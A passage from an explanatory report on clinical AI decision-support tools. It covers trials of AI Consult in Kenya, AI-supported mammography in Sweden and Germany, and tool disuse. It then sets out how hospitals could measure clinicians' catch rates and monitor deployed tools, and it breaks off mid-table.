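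Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The tool looks worse in the raw figures and better in the adjusted ones, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at the busiest clinic for unrelated reasons, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Agweyu and colleagues put the likely effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

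The tool had a clearer effect on the records. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better clinical decision-making. It may be, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a good plan may be the officer's own revision or text she pasted in. The patient benefits either way if the advice is right, but an officer is likely to notice wrong advice only if she has thought about it.

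### What clinicians did with the warnings

The trial is unusually informative about reliance because its expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, assessing both the advice and the officers' responses. The panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 alerts, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

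That leaves 716 unjustified responses. Only 82 alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice. Officers fully followed advice only 195 times, so in at least 439 cases they did not fully follow good advice and had no reason that satisfied the panel. The main problem with these alerts was therefore under-reliance, not blind acceptance. Some of these officers may have had reasons the panel could not see, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. "Partly followed" also covers both officers who took the important half of a suggestion and officers who took the trivial half.

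Only the 42 unsafe alerts bear on the catch rate, and they are too few for a precise estimate. If officers had rejected exactly half of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The sample of 1,000 also contains no green or yellow results, so if the tool missed a case of pneumonia and showed a green tick, the sample would not include the officer's error of omission.

In AI Consult, the officer enters a diagnosis before the software comments on it, a step that researchers elsewhere have to add. The entries therefore include a first answer, the advice and a final answer, which are enough to calculate repair and resistance rates once experts have judged all three. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release officers' entries paired with the tool's responses within a year of publication, so outside researchers could attempt this. However, the first diagnosis may not be fully independent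 of the tool, which may already have commented on the patient's history. An officer who expects a check may also take less care over her first entry.

The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events during the study (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that care is equally safe with and without the tool.

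### Why an earlier study looked more favourable

Korom and colleagues had studied AI Consult in 39,849 visits to 15 of the same network's clinics. Independent physicians reviewed records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, since both found better decisions in the written records but no clear improvement in patients.

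The gap between the results on paper and patient outcomes is not surprising, because many illnesses in primary care get better despite a mistake. The earlier study's figures imply that the tool prevented a treatment error in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors led to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients. An effect of that size is well within the range consistent with the trial's results, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from no effect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%.

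Differences in uptake may also have mattered. In the earlier study, Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool, and the effect grew once it did. The trial added no incentives or enforcement because it was meant to test the tool under routine conditions.

Exposure to AI Consult may also have influenced the trial's comparison group. Penda had offered a first version of the tool since February 2024, and some officers in that group had probably used it before the trial. During the trial, they shared clinics with officers who had the tool, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to it. This exposure would make the two groups more alike.

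Past use could have a lasting effect because officers seem to learn from the alerts. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that the tool helped clinicians improve their own practice. That is plausible, but clinicians could also have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up. For example, a missing vital sign triggered a red alert, which a clinician could avoid by measuring the patient's temperature or by entering a normal reading without measuring it. Spot checks of the measurements would show whether clinicians were actually taking them.

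In the earlier study, both physicians and language models graded the visits. Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. This may be because a model rates text more favourably when another model has shaped it, which is a reason to have people judge the main outcome of such a trial. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made both GPT-4.1 and the model behind the tool. Agweyu and colleagues' trial had a more independent team, though two of its authors hold Penda stock options.

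### Why rare harms need very large samples

Even if the tool caused no serious harm to any of the 4,693 patients in its group, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one patient in 1,560. This estimate uses a standard rule of thumb that when researchers see no events in *n* patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so the trial does not rule out four or five serious harms a week across its clinics.

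Comparing two groups is harder because hospital admissions and deaths also happen for reasons unrelated to the tool. A trial needs about 110,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from four such events per 1,000 patients to three. If it allows for the similarity between patients of the same clinician, as the Kenyan trial did, it needs about 165,000. Agweyu and colleagues received a similar estimate of more than 100,000 and decided not to extend the trial.

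Harm from following wrong advice is rarer still, because several things have to go wrong in turn. A rough calculation combines figures from the two Kenyan studies with two guesses:

- The tool raises a red alert in 35% of visits, and 4.2% of those alerts contain unsafe advice, so unsafe advice appears in about 1.5% of visits.
- Officers follow half of the unsafe advice (a guess).
- One in 50 of the patients concerned ends up in hospital as a result (also a guess).

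The result is about 1.5 extra admissions per 10,000 visits, or fewer than one among all the patients who had the tool in the trial. Researchers would need more than five million patients to detect that difference against the usual rate of admissions and deaths. No hospital network will run a trial that large for each tool. If the concern is wrong advice, counting how often clinicians accept it makes more sense than waiting for admissions, because acceptance happens earlier and is more common.

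### Better detection without a catch rate

The Swedish mammography trial, known as MASAI, was large enough to measure an outcome that matters to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan.

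According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the software, Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions on the image.

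Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers, which appear after a negative screen and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Together, these results are strong evidence for AI-supported screening as a whole.

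It is much weaker evidence about the radiologists' judgement. Consider two invented screening teams, each reading scans from 1,000 healthy women and each recalling 15 of them for unnecessary tests, so that both correctly clear 98.5%:

| | Scans wrongly marked by the AI | Wrong marks rejected | Recalls from wrong marks | Other needless recalls | Women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 100 | 98 (98%) | 2 | 13 | 98.5% |
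| Team 2 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 98.5% |

Team 1 catches nearly every false alarm and Team 2 catches none, but the two teams look the same in a trial that reports only the last column.

The Swedish radiologists cannot have been as passive as Team 2. Transpara's makers calibrate it so that roughly one scan in ten gets the highest risk score, while *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a recall rate of 2.2% with AI in the interim analysis. Even if every recalled woman had the highest score, radiologists must have cleared more than three-quarters of the scans in that group. But a high score is not a recommendation to recall, and anyone who knew how rare cancer is would clear most of these scans. This calculation does not show how often radiologists dismissed a particular wrong mark, or how many correct marks they also dismissed.

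*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German study of software with a "safety net" alert. The radiologist first reads the scan without this alert. If she judges the scan unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the software shows her the region and asks her to accept or reject the suggestion. Every alert is therefore a recorded disagreement between the radiologist and the AI in which her first answer is known.

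Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, all in women whom a radiologist had been about to clear. Other radiologists reviewed suspicious scans in a conference before recalling anyone, so accepting an alert meant asking for a second look. The 1,156 rejections are harder to assess because most of those women would have had no further tests at that point, so only later cancers can show which rejections were wrong.

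The study also contains a possible sign of complacency. The software tagged more than half of all scans as "normal", but radiologists saw the tag only when they used the AI viewer. They found 20 cancers in the 154,891 scans tagged normal that they read with the viewer (0.13 per 1,000), and 25 in the 107,164 that they read without it (0.23 per 1,000). When using the viewer, they spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag.

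This might mean the reassuring label led them to miss cancers. But they sent about 5% of these scans to the conference in both groups, which suggests the label did not make them less willing to raise concerns. The cancer counts are small, and radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the viewer, so the two sets of scans may have differed from the start. A randomised version of this comparison would be useful.

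### Tools that clinicians stop using

All of these measurements assume that clinicians look at the AI's output, but many stop looking when it is optional. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The study included 1,138 patients across one unit that had the tool and a parallel unit that did not. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

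Use also fell within each shift, with the odds that a physician would open the tool dropping by 28% for every additional hour at work. At that rate, a physician with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is likely, although the department may also get busier or the mix of patients may change during a shift. Physicians were still selective about when they used the tool, and were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations.

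This pattern complicates any study of reliance, because physicians seldom ask for advice late in a shift, when they are tired and may be most likely to accept wrong advice. A catch rate calculated from the cases in which they opened the tool would mostly measure how well they catch errors when they are fresh. The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence of vigilance, because physicians can't follow wrong advice they never saw.

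A larger British trial shows how disuse can affect a randomised comparison. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive a stethoscope with AI that detects signs of three heart conditions or to carry on as usual. After 12 months, the practices with the device had detected no more heart failure than the others. Their detection rate was 6% lower, with an interval from 14% lower to 2% higher.

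The 96 practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with it, fewer than two per 100 patients. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of these practices had stopped using the device or were using it infrequently. Pillay's commentary on the trial, *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, reports that five practices made 34% of the recordings.

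News coverage before the full publication had been much more positive because it drew on a different analysis, in which patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison loses the protection of randomisation and covers only about half of the patients examined, since the researchers could not link the rest to their records. Doctors are more likely to use the device when they already suspect heart disease, so the higher rate may reflect their suspicion as well as the AI's accuracy. Statistical matching can only partly correct for this.

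Whether the doctors were right to stop using the device is a separate question. Two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, so some doctors may have decided that the extra tests were not worthwhile. Others found the device inconvenient. One of the trial's lead researchers told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that it added steps to routine care and connected poorly with electronic records. Only the first group exercised judgement about the tool, but neither group leaves recordings, so a trial has to ask doctors why they stopped.

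Making advice unavoidable, as AI Consult does with its red alerts, solves this problem but brings back alert fatigue. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review of 54 randomised trials, found that decision-support tools with neutral or mixed results had often delivered their output as interruptive alerts. Few studies collect the figures that would help designers choose between optional and unavoidable advice. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covered 50 studies, of which six reported how often clinicians used the tool and four reported how often they overrode its alerts.

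### A trial that would measure judgement

None of these trials was designed to measure judgement, but a new trial that was could combine their best features. Suppose a network of clinics uses a tool like AI Consult. For each visit, the software randomises whether it asks the clinician for a first decision and when it shows the advice. The AI assesses every patient, even when the clinician does not see its output until she has finished.

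| First decision recorded? | When the advice appears | What the visits show |
|---|---|---|
| No | From the start | Decisions in ordinary use |
| Yes | After the first decision | How often advice repairs or overturns her answer |
| Yes | After the final decision | How often she changes her mind without advice |
| No | After the final decision | Decisions without advice or extra questions |

Clinicians would record a first decision in only a small random share of visits, perhaps one in 20, because the extra step can change how they decide. Comparing the first and second rows shows how much the whole procedure of answering first changes the final decision, and comparing the third and fourth shows the effect of the question alone.

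The most important comparison uses only visits in which the AI was wrong, and sets those where the clinician saw its advice against those where the advice was hidden. Suppose that clinicians reach the right decision in 70% of visits with hidden advice and 60% of visits with visible advice. Because the advice was shown at random, researchers could conclude that seeing wrong advice lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. They would not need to record clinicians' answers before showing the advice, but they would need a reliable way to identify the AI's errors in both groups. The same comparison for correct advice shows how much the tool helps.

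Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% requires about 350 cases of wrong advice in each group. At the Kenyan rates, experts would have to review about 17,000 red alerts from about 48,000 visits to find them, before allowing for clustering. The trial would be large and expensive, but only modestly bigger than Korom and colleagues' study and about a hundredth of the size needed to detect the resulting hospital admissions. A separate random sample of green results would cover errors of omission.

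The experts should not know whether the clinician saw any advice. Hiding a label is not enough, because a note full of the tool's phrases would reveal that the clinician had seen it. Researchers could instead give the experts the diagnosis, orders and key findings in a standard format, much as the Kenyan panel judged treatment failures from standardised summaries. Different experts should judge the AI's advice. In some visits, a second clinician should also see the patient independently, in case the advice led the first not to ask an important question.

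The trial should last at least a year, because the emergency department study's four weeks were too short to show how prolonged use changes the way clinicians check advice. Researchers would compare the catch rate in the first month with the rates at six and twelve months, and report each rate alongside the share of visits in which clinicians opened the advice. Clinicians who stop using the tool need to stay in the analysis, or the results will cover only those who chose to keep using it. Routine logs could supply much of this information at little cost. A final period without the AI could test whether clinicians' own skills had changed.

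### Who gets the advice, and the ethical limits

A weakness of varying the advice from patient to patient is that clinicians learn from it. A clinician who has seen ten alerts about unnecessary antibiotics may be less likely to prescribe them to the next patient, even when the software shows no alert. Agweyu and colleagues rejected randomisation by patient for this reason. The proposed trial therefore needs an additional group of clinicians who never see the advice.

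Cluster randomisation assigns all the patients of a clinician, ward or practice to the same group. This limits the spread of learning between groups but requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Kenyan researchers assumed they would need 50% more patients for this reason, so that 9,000 would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones. Randomising whole clinics would have further reduced contact between the groups, but 16 clinics are too few to form well-balanced groups.

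The ethical difficulty is consent, because a patient who objects to a tool given to a whole practice may have to go elsewhere. The Kenyan researchers told patients that clinicians might use AI and obtained written consent from each one, but that is hardly practical for the 1.5 million people registered with the British practices. Clinicians are research subjects too, and the trial would record their mistakes. They may need protection from employers who want to use the results to discipline them, although researchers who discover that someone is practising dangerously cannot keep that secret.

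Silent running means running the AI without showing its output. The German study did this in its comparison group, and the proposed trial depends on it. Silent running is easy to justify before a tool's first use, when nobody knows whether the output is any good, but harder when the software has flagged a probable cancer and the radiologist is about to send the woman home.

One solution is to release the output after the clinician has committed to a decision but before the patient can come to harm. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD did something similar. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to a conference even if neither of them had selected it. This preserves the record of what the radiologists decided unaided. It can't show what would have happened to the patients if the output had stayed hidden, but that is a reasonable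 sacrifice. With sepsis, where an hour's delay can matter, the most urgent alerts may have to appear at once, so the trial would provide the least evidence about judgement in the most dangerous cases.

Hospitals often prefer a stepped-wedge trial, which introduces the tool in stages. Twelve wards might all begin without the tool, then three wards, chosen at random, would start using it every two months until all of them have it. This suits a hospital that cannot train everyone at once, and every ward eventually gets the tool. But the visits with the tool come later on average than the visits without it, so researchers can mistake the effects of a winter flu season or a software update for an effect of the tool. There is also no comparison group after the last wards start, which is when researchers would want to know whether a year of use has made clinicians less careful.

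Promising the tool to every ward also assumes that it works. If clinicians on the first three wards begin to accept dangerous advice, three more wards are still due to get the tool two months later. An independent committee should therefore see the catch rate before each step and have the power to stop the rollout. This requires experts to judge the clinicians' decisions within weeks, rather than after the trial ends.

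## Monitoring after a tool enters routine care

After a trial ends, the tool stays in use while the software, patients and staff change. A radiologist who caught most of the tool's errors in the first month may have stopped looking for them by the second year. Post-deployment monitoring, which means continuing to measure an AI tool, its users and its effects after it enters routine care, could reveal this. But most published methods measure the software's accuracy and collect little data about the clinicians who review its output.

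### How much monitoring takes place

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The brief article does not name the review. Its claim that oversight vanishes at launch also goes further than the finding, since a study may describe how a team built a tool and leave out what the hospital did later. Still, a hospital looking for an example to copy would have found none in those studies.

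A second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), also found little published evidence. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to clinical AI after developers finish building it, and included 18 studies or reports. Only one of their five categories of evidence covers direct monitoring of tools in live use. The others cover silent running, monitoring methods, robustness tests, and studies of governance and staff. The live evidence came mainly from radiology and high-income settings. The review also found that monitoring was more useful when a hospital had decided in advance how to correct a problem. It did not include a systematic search of hospitals' own reports, so practice may be better than the journals suggest.

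*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews with people who run these tools. Most institutions or research groups relied on ad hoc monitoring methods. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each tool once a year. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources that described monitoring methods, but only nine indicated that anyone had tested or implemented them in a clinic.

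A hospital can also measure the wrong thing. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model ranked patients by risk well enough to pass the usual statistical test, but most of its high-risk alerts were wrong, and a team that receives ten such alerts a week soon learns to ignore them. IHI therefore recommends that hospitals track whether clinicians use a tool and act on its advice, as well as its accuracy and its effect on patients. Tracking clinicians' actions brings monitoring closer to their judgement, but it doesn't show whether they were right to act.

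### Stanford Health Care's framework

Stanford Health Care in California has published one of the more detailed accounts of monitoring in practice, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). The framework it describes requires a plan for each tool that states what staff will measure, when they will review the results, who must act on them and what that person should do. The measures cover system integrity (whether the software runs), performance (whether its output is right) and impact (whether it benefits patients and clinicians).

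OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework, lists who is responsible for each part. The table combines that list with measures that *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports for ChatEHR, Stanford's software for using language models with patient records. Its last column gives examples of suitable responses.

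| Principle | Measures | Owners | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Errors, time-outs, response times, number of records processed | Data and operations engineers | Repair a data feed or connection |
| Performance | Clinicians' agreement, accuracy on cases that clinicians have labelled, unsupported claims in summaries | Data scientists and informaticists | Change the instructions to the model, retrain it or replace it |
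| Impact | Share of flagged patients who receive follow-up, time saved, how often staff open the output | Business analysts and the department that uses the tool | Change the workflow or retire the tool |

Some of the integrity checks matter directly to reviewers. Stanford periodically re-extracts the records of a few test patients and compares them with the original copies. If a laboratory changed its codes and blood results stopped reaching the software, this check could find the missing data, which a clinician who saw only a plausible recommendation might miss.

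ChatEHR uses models from outside companies, which can update or withdraw them on their own schedule, so Stanford reruns its labelled test cases whenever a model changes. *Trust but verify*, a conference talk (Keyes, 2025), describes a monthly report in which one ageing model produced far more unsupported claims about patients than the two others in use, which led to a recommendation to replace it. OwnYourAI describes an impact review of a tool that predicts peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The measures fell short of their thresholds, so staff changed the workflow, and more of the patients then received the recommended tests.

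For ChatEHR's fixed tasks, such as finding patients who might benefit from hospice care, the main performance measure is how often clinicians agree with the model. They agreed in 81% of responses on the hospice tool and 77.9% on one that suggests patients for joint care by surgeons and other physicians. A tool that looks for infections after surgery has a target of 10%, because Stanford designed it to flag many patients so that it misses few infections. A hospital therefore cannot set one acceptable agreement rate for all its tools.

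Keyes says that the data science team investigates if disagreement with a tool rises over time. This is a sensible way to detect faulty software, but it works only while clinicians remain alert. The next table shows a hypothetical tool that gets worse over a year while its reviewers get less careful.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 20% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 35% |
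| Right recommendations that clinicians reject | 2% | 2% |
| Disagreement rate | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, as a share of all recommendations | 6% | 19.5% |

The disagreement rate falls, which looks like an improvement on the dashboard, while the share of patients affected by accepted errors more than triples. Stanford adds clinicians' verdicts to its labelled test cases, so a wrong recommendation that a tired reviewer accepts may become part of the standard for judging the next model. Having a second clinician label a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the model's answer, would limit the damage.

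The impact figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Of the patients whom the hospice tool flagged and a clinician confirmed, 20% received a referral to inpatient hospice care. Some of the others may have declined, or become suitable only later. In other cases, the clinician may have clicked "agree" without intending to act on it. Stanford could separate these explanations by asking about a small sample of confirmed patients who got no referral.

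The gap in the evidence is wider for ChatEHR's chat interface, where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record. Shah and colleagues used an automated method to check 719 summaries from the first three months after full launch. On average, a summary contained 0.73 claims that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries contained at least two such claims. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of that feedback was positive.

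Clinicians may have noticed many of these errors and not reported them. The hospital could find out by comparing each faulty summary with the note that the clinician later signed. For example, a summary might give a potassium level of 5.0 when the record has 3.5. If the signed note also has 5.0, nobody caught the error. If it has 3.5, the clinician probably either caught the error or never used the summary. Stanford already tracks how often staff open and copy the output of its fixed tasks, so adding this comparison would be a modest extension.

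### Flagging doubtful outputs

Clinicians might catch more errors if they knew which outputs to doubt. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The researchers trained five other models, each with a different design, to do the same task. When the main software reads a scan, the five models read it too, and the system reports the percentage of them that agree with the main result. The system needs only the main software's answer, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

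The radiologist uses the agreement score to decide whether to have more, similar or less confidence in the software's result. If agreement is high, she can proceed. If it is lower, she looks again, and if it is very low, she might ask a colleague. In an ordinary workflow, every scan comes with the same warning that AI can make mistakes, which is easy to ignore.

Fang and colleagues tested the system on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main software reported a bleed, they found that alerts about uncertainty would improve accuracy at every level of disease they considered. When it reported no bleed, the value of an alert depended on how common bleeds were. Some invented figures show why. Suppose that the alert picks up 60% of missed bleeds but also appears on 10% of scans that really are clear:

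| Per 1,000 scans that the software calls clear | Bleeds are rare | Bleeds are common |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 5 | 50 |
| Missed bleeds that trigger an alert | 3 | 30 |
| False alarms | About 100 | 95 |
| False alarms for each missed bleed found | About 33 | About 3 |

An emergency department that scans many head injuries might accept three false alarms for each bleed. At a clinic with mostly healthy patients, radiologists would probably start to dismiss the alerts, and the clinic would need a stricter threshold.

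When the system was wrong, the scan usually showed something that radiologists also find hard to detect, such as a very faint bleed. The system and the five models might then all classify the scan as clear, and the radiologist would be most reassured about a scan that needed the closest look. Fang and colleagues also found that the system worked less well for some gender, age and racial groups, so the alerts could direct attention away from these patients.

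These results come from a dataset, so they do not establish how radiologists would respond to the score at work. A hospital could test this by hiding the score on a random share of scans. If radiologists who see the score catch more errors on flagged scans and just as many on the others, the score has helped. If they catch fewer on unflagged scans, they have stopped checking where the models agree, and the hospital must weigh those losses against the gains. The software could preserve the radiologist's own assessment by showing the score only after she has read the scan.

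### A record that would make judgement visible

Some monitoring plans already include clinicians' behaviour. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes physicians' override practice in monitoring after launch, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds how quickly users respond. An override rate alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, as clinicians A and B showed. To tell them apart, hospitals would need to keep a fuller record of each encounter with the software.

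The next table shows such a record for the woman recovering from bowel surgery. In this version, the physician examines her and decides that the sepsis alert is wrong.

| Field | Example entry | Use in research |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | High sepsis risk, with pulse and temperature as the main reasons, on screen at 14:02 | Establishes what the physician knew from the software, and when |
| Model version | Version 3.2, with its alert threshold | Links a change in behaviour to an update |
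| Time open | 50 seconds | Helps to identify reviews too short to include a check |
| Evidence consulted | Blood results and nursing notes opened, bedside examination at 14:10 | Shows whether she looked beyond the alert |
| Response | Override, with pain relief and repeat blood tests ordered | Shows what she did instead |
| Reason | "Pain after dressing change, pulse settled with treatment" | Shows whether the reason is specific to this patient |
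| Later outcome | No infection, by expert review after three days | Makes it possible to judge the advice and the override |

In this record, a careful review would differ from a hasty click in how long the alert was open and what evidence the clinician consulted. Both fields can mislead, since the software doesn't capture a conversation in the corridor, so they are more useful for choosing cases to investigate than for grading individuals. The record should also include the clinician's first answer wherever the workflow collects one. Hospitals would also need to log silent outputs, such as a low sepsis score or a scan with no marks, because otherwise the data would leave out errors of omission.

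Parts of this monitoring already exist. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, software that runs during live consultations. It stores the requests to its language models and their responses, and staff can audit a session afterwards. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a log for patient triage that includes the model version, the software's confidence and the number of missing vital signs. Both logs record far more about the software than about the person using it.

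*Policy Cards* proposes keeping the entries for 365 days. That may be enough for triage, where the outcome is usually clear within weeks. With software that reads chest X-rays, a missed tumour may be discovered only after the hospital has deleted the record of who saw what. The time limit should depend on how long the relevant outcome takes to appear. The hospital also has to store the exact text a language model produced, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

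### When staff feel watched

Managers could use a log of everything physicians open, and for how long, to identify those who work slowly. The log could also be used against a physician in court, where a four-second review would be hard to explain. Some clinicians might respond by avoiding the tool, and others by writing reasons that protect themselves rather than describe what they thought.

Clinicians can also learn to satisfy the measure. If the hospital sets a minimum reading time, a busy physician can leave the alert open while she makes a phone call. If it counts the evidence consulted, she can open the blood results without reading them. When reasons are compulsory, clinicians tend to enter a stock phrase such as "not clinically indicated". The Kenyan clinicians were similarly tempted to type in a normal temperature.

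A clinician's catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they reject, is harder to fake than reading times or clicks because the clinician does not know which recommendations are wrong. The hospital still has to report it alongside the share of correct recommendations they reject. Reading times and clicks should never become targets. Reviewers can best use them to decide which cases to examine.

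A quality team could also hold the individual records and give managers only department-wide results, with a written exception for dangerous practice. Clinicians should know what the log contains and be able to see their own entries. The software could ask for a reason in a random one in 20 cases, whether the clinician accepted or overrode the recommendation. This would limit the work and make overriding less of a burden compared with accepting. It is unclear whether these measures would be enough to win clinicians' trust, but a hospital could study this by introducing the log in some departments first.

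### When a correct warning looks false

The patient's later outcome is the most valuable field in the record and the easiest to misread. If a physician acts on a correct warning, treatment may prevent the event that the software predicted, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Andersen and colleagues note that this can make a model with stable performance appear to deteriorate.

The same problem distorts measures of judgement. Consider 100 warnings of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. Sixty are correct, meaning that the patient would develop shock without treatment, and 40 are wrong. Physicians act on 50 of the correct warnings and 20 of the wrong ones. Among the 50 patients treated after a correct warning, treatment prevents shock in 40, and the other ten still develop it. Physicians override the remaining ten correct warnings, and all ten of those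 patients develop shock.

An analyst who counts a warning as correct only if shock followed would find 20 correct warnings and 80 wrong ones:

| | In truth | Judged by what happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Catch rate (wrong warnings overridden) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Correct warnings overridden | 10 of 60 (17%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

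These physicians actually override wrong warnings three times as often as correct ones, but the outcomes make it look as if they override correct warnings twice as often as wrong ones, which would be worse than choosing at random. The distortion is larger when the treatment is more effective. If a hospital retrained its software on these outcomes, it could make the software stop warning about the patients whom treatment saves.

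One remedy is to have experts judge the warning without knowing how the patient fared afterwards, using evidence that treatment could not have changed, such as blood samples taken before the first dose of antibiotics. This is probably the best default for measuring judgement, because experts have to review cases for the catch rate anyway. Some cases will remain unsettled, since even a good expert may not know who would have developed shock without treatment.

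Another option is to run the software silently for a random share of patients and see what happens to them without the warning. This gives the clearest answer, but hiding the 100 warnings in the example would withhold useful alerts about 60 patients in danger. Withholding warnings is easier to defend for low-risk predictions. Analysts can instead estimate what would have happened without treatment from similar patients who did not receive it. That estimate will be wrong if physicians treated the sicker patients for reasons they never wrote down.

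Hospitals can also monitor a tool without outcome data by watching for changes in the software's input data and scores. A sudden rise in high scores after a laboratory replaces its equipment would be a reason to investigate. Andersen and colleagues warn that the link between such changes and the software's real performance is highly unpredictable. This method also does not show whether clinicians caught the resulting errors.

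### How many cases experts must review

To measure a catch rate in routine care, experts have to find the software's errors, and most of the cases they review will contain none. Suppose that the true catch rate is about 70% and the hospital wants to know it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives the number of AI errors it needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

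If 2% of outputs are wrong, finding 81 errors in a random sample takes about 4,050 reviews (81 ÷ 0.02). At ten minutes each, that is 675 hours of expert time. Halving the error rate to 1% would double the number of reviews, so the tool's reviewers become harder to assess as the tool improves.

Experts can save time by concentrating on cases that are more likely to contain an error, such as those where the clinician disagreed with the software or where a monitoring system, like the one for brain bleeds, marked the output as doubtful. Both signs are already available in many workflows. The table shows a hypothetical year with 100,000 outputs, of which 2,000 were wrong. An error counts as caught if the clinician disagreed with the wrong output.

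| Group | Outputs | AI errors | Cases reviewed | Errors found | Outputs each reviewed case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
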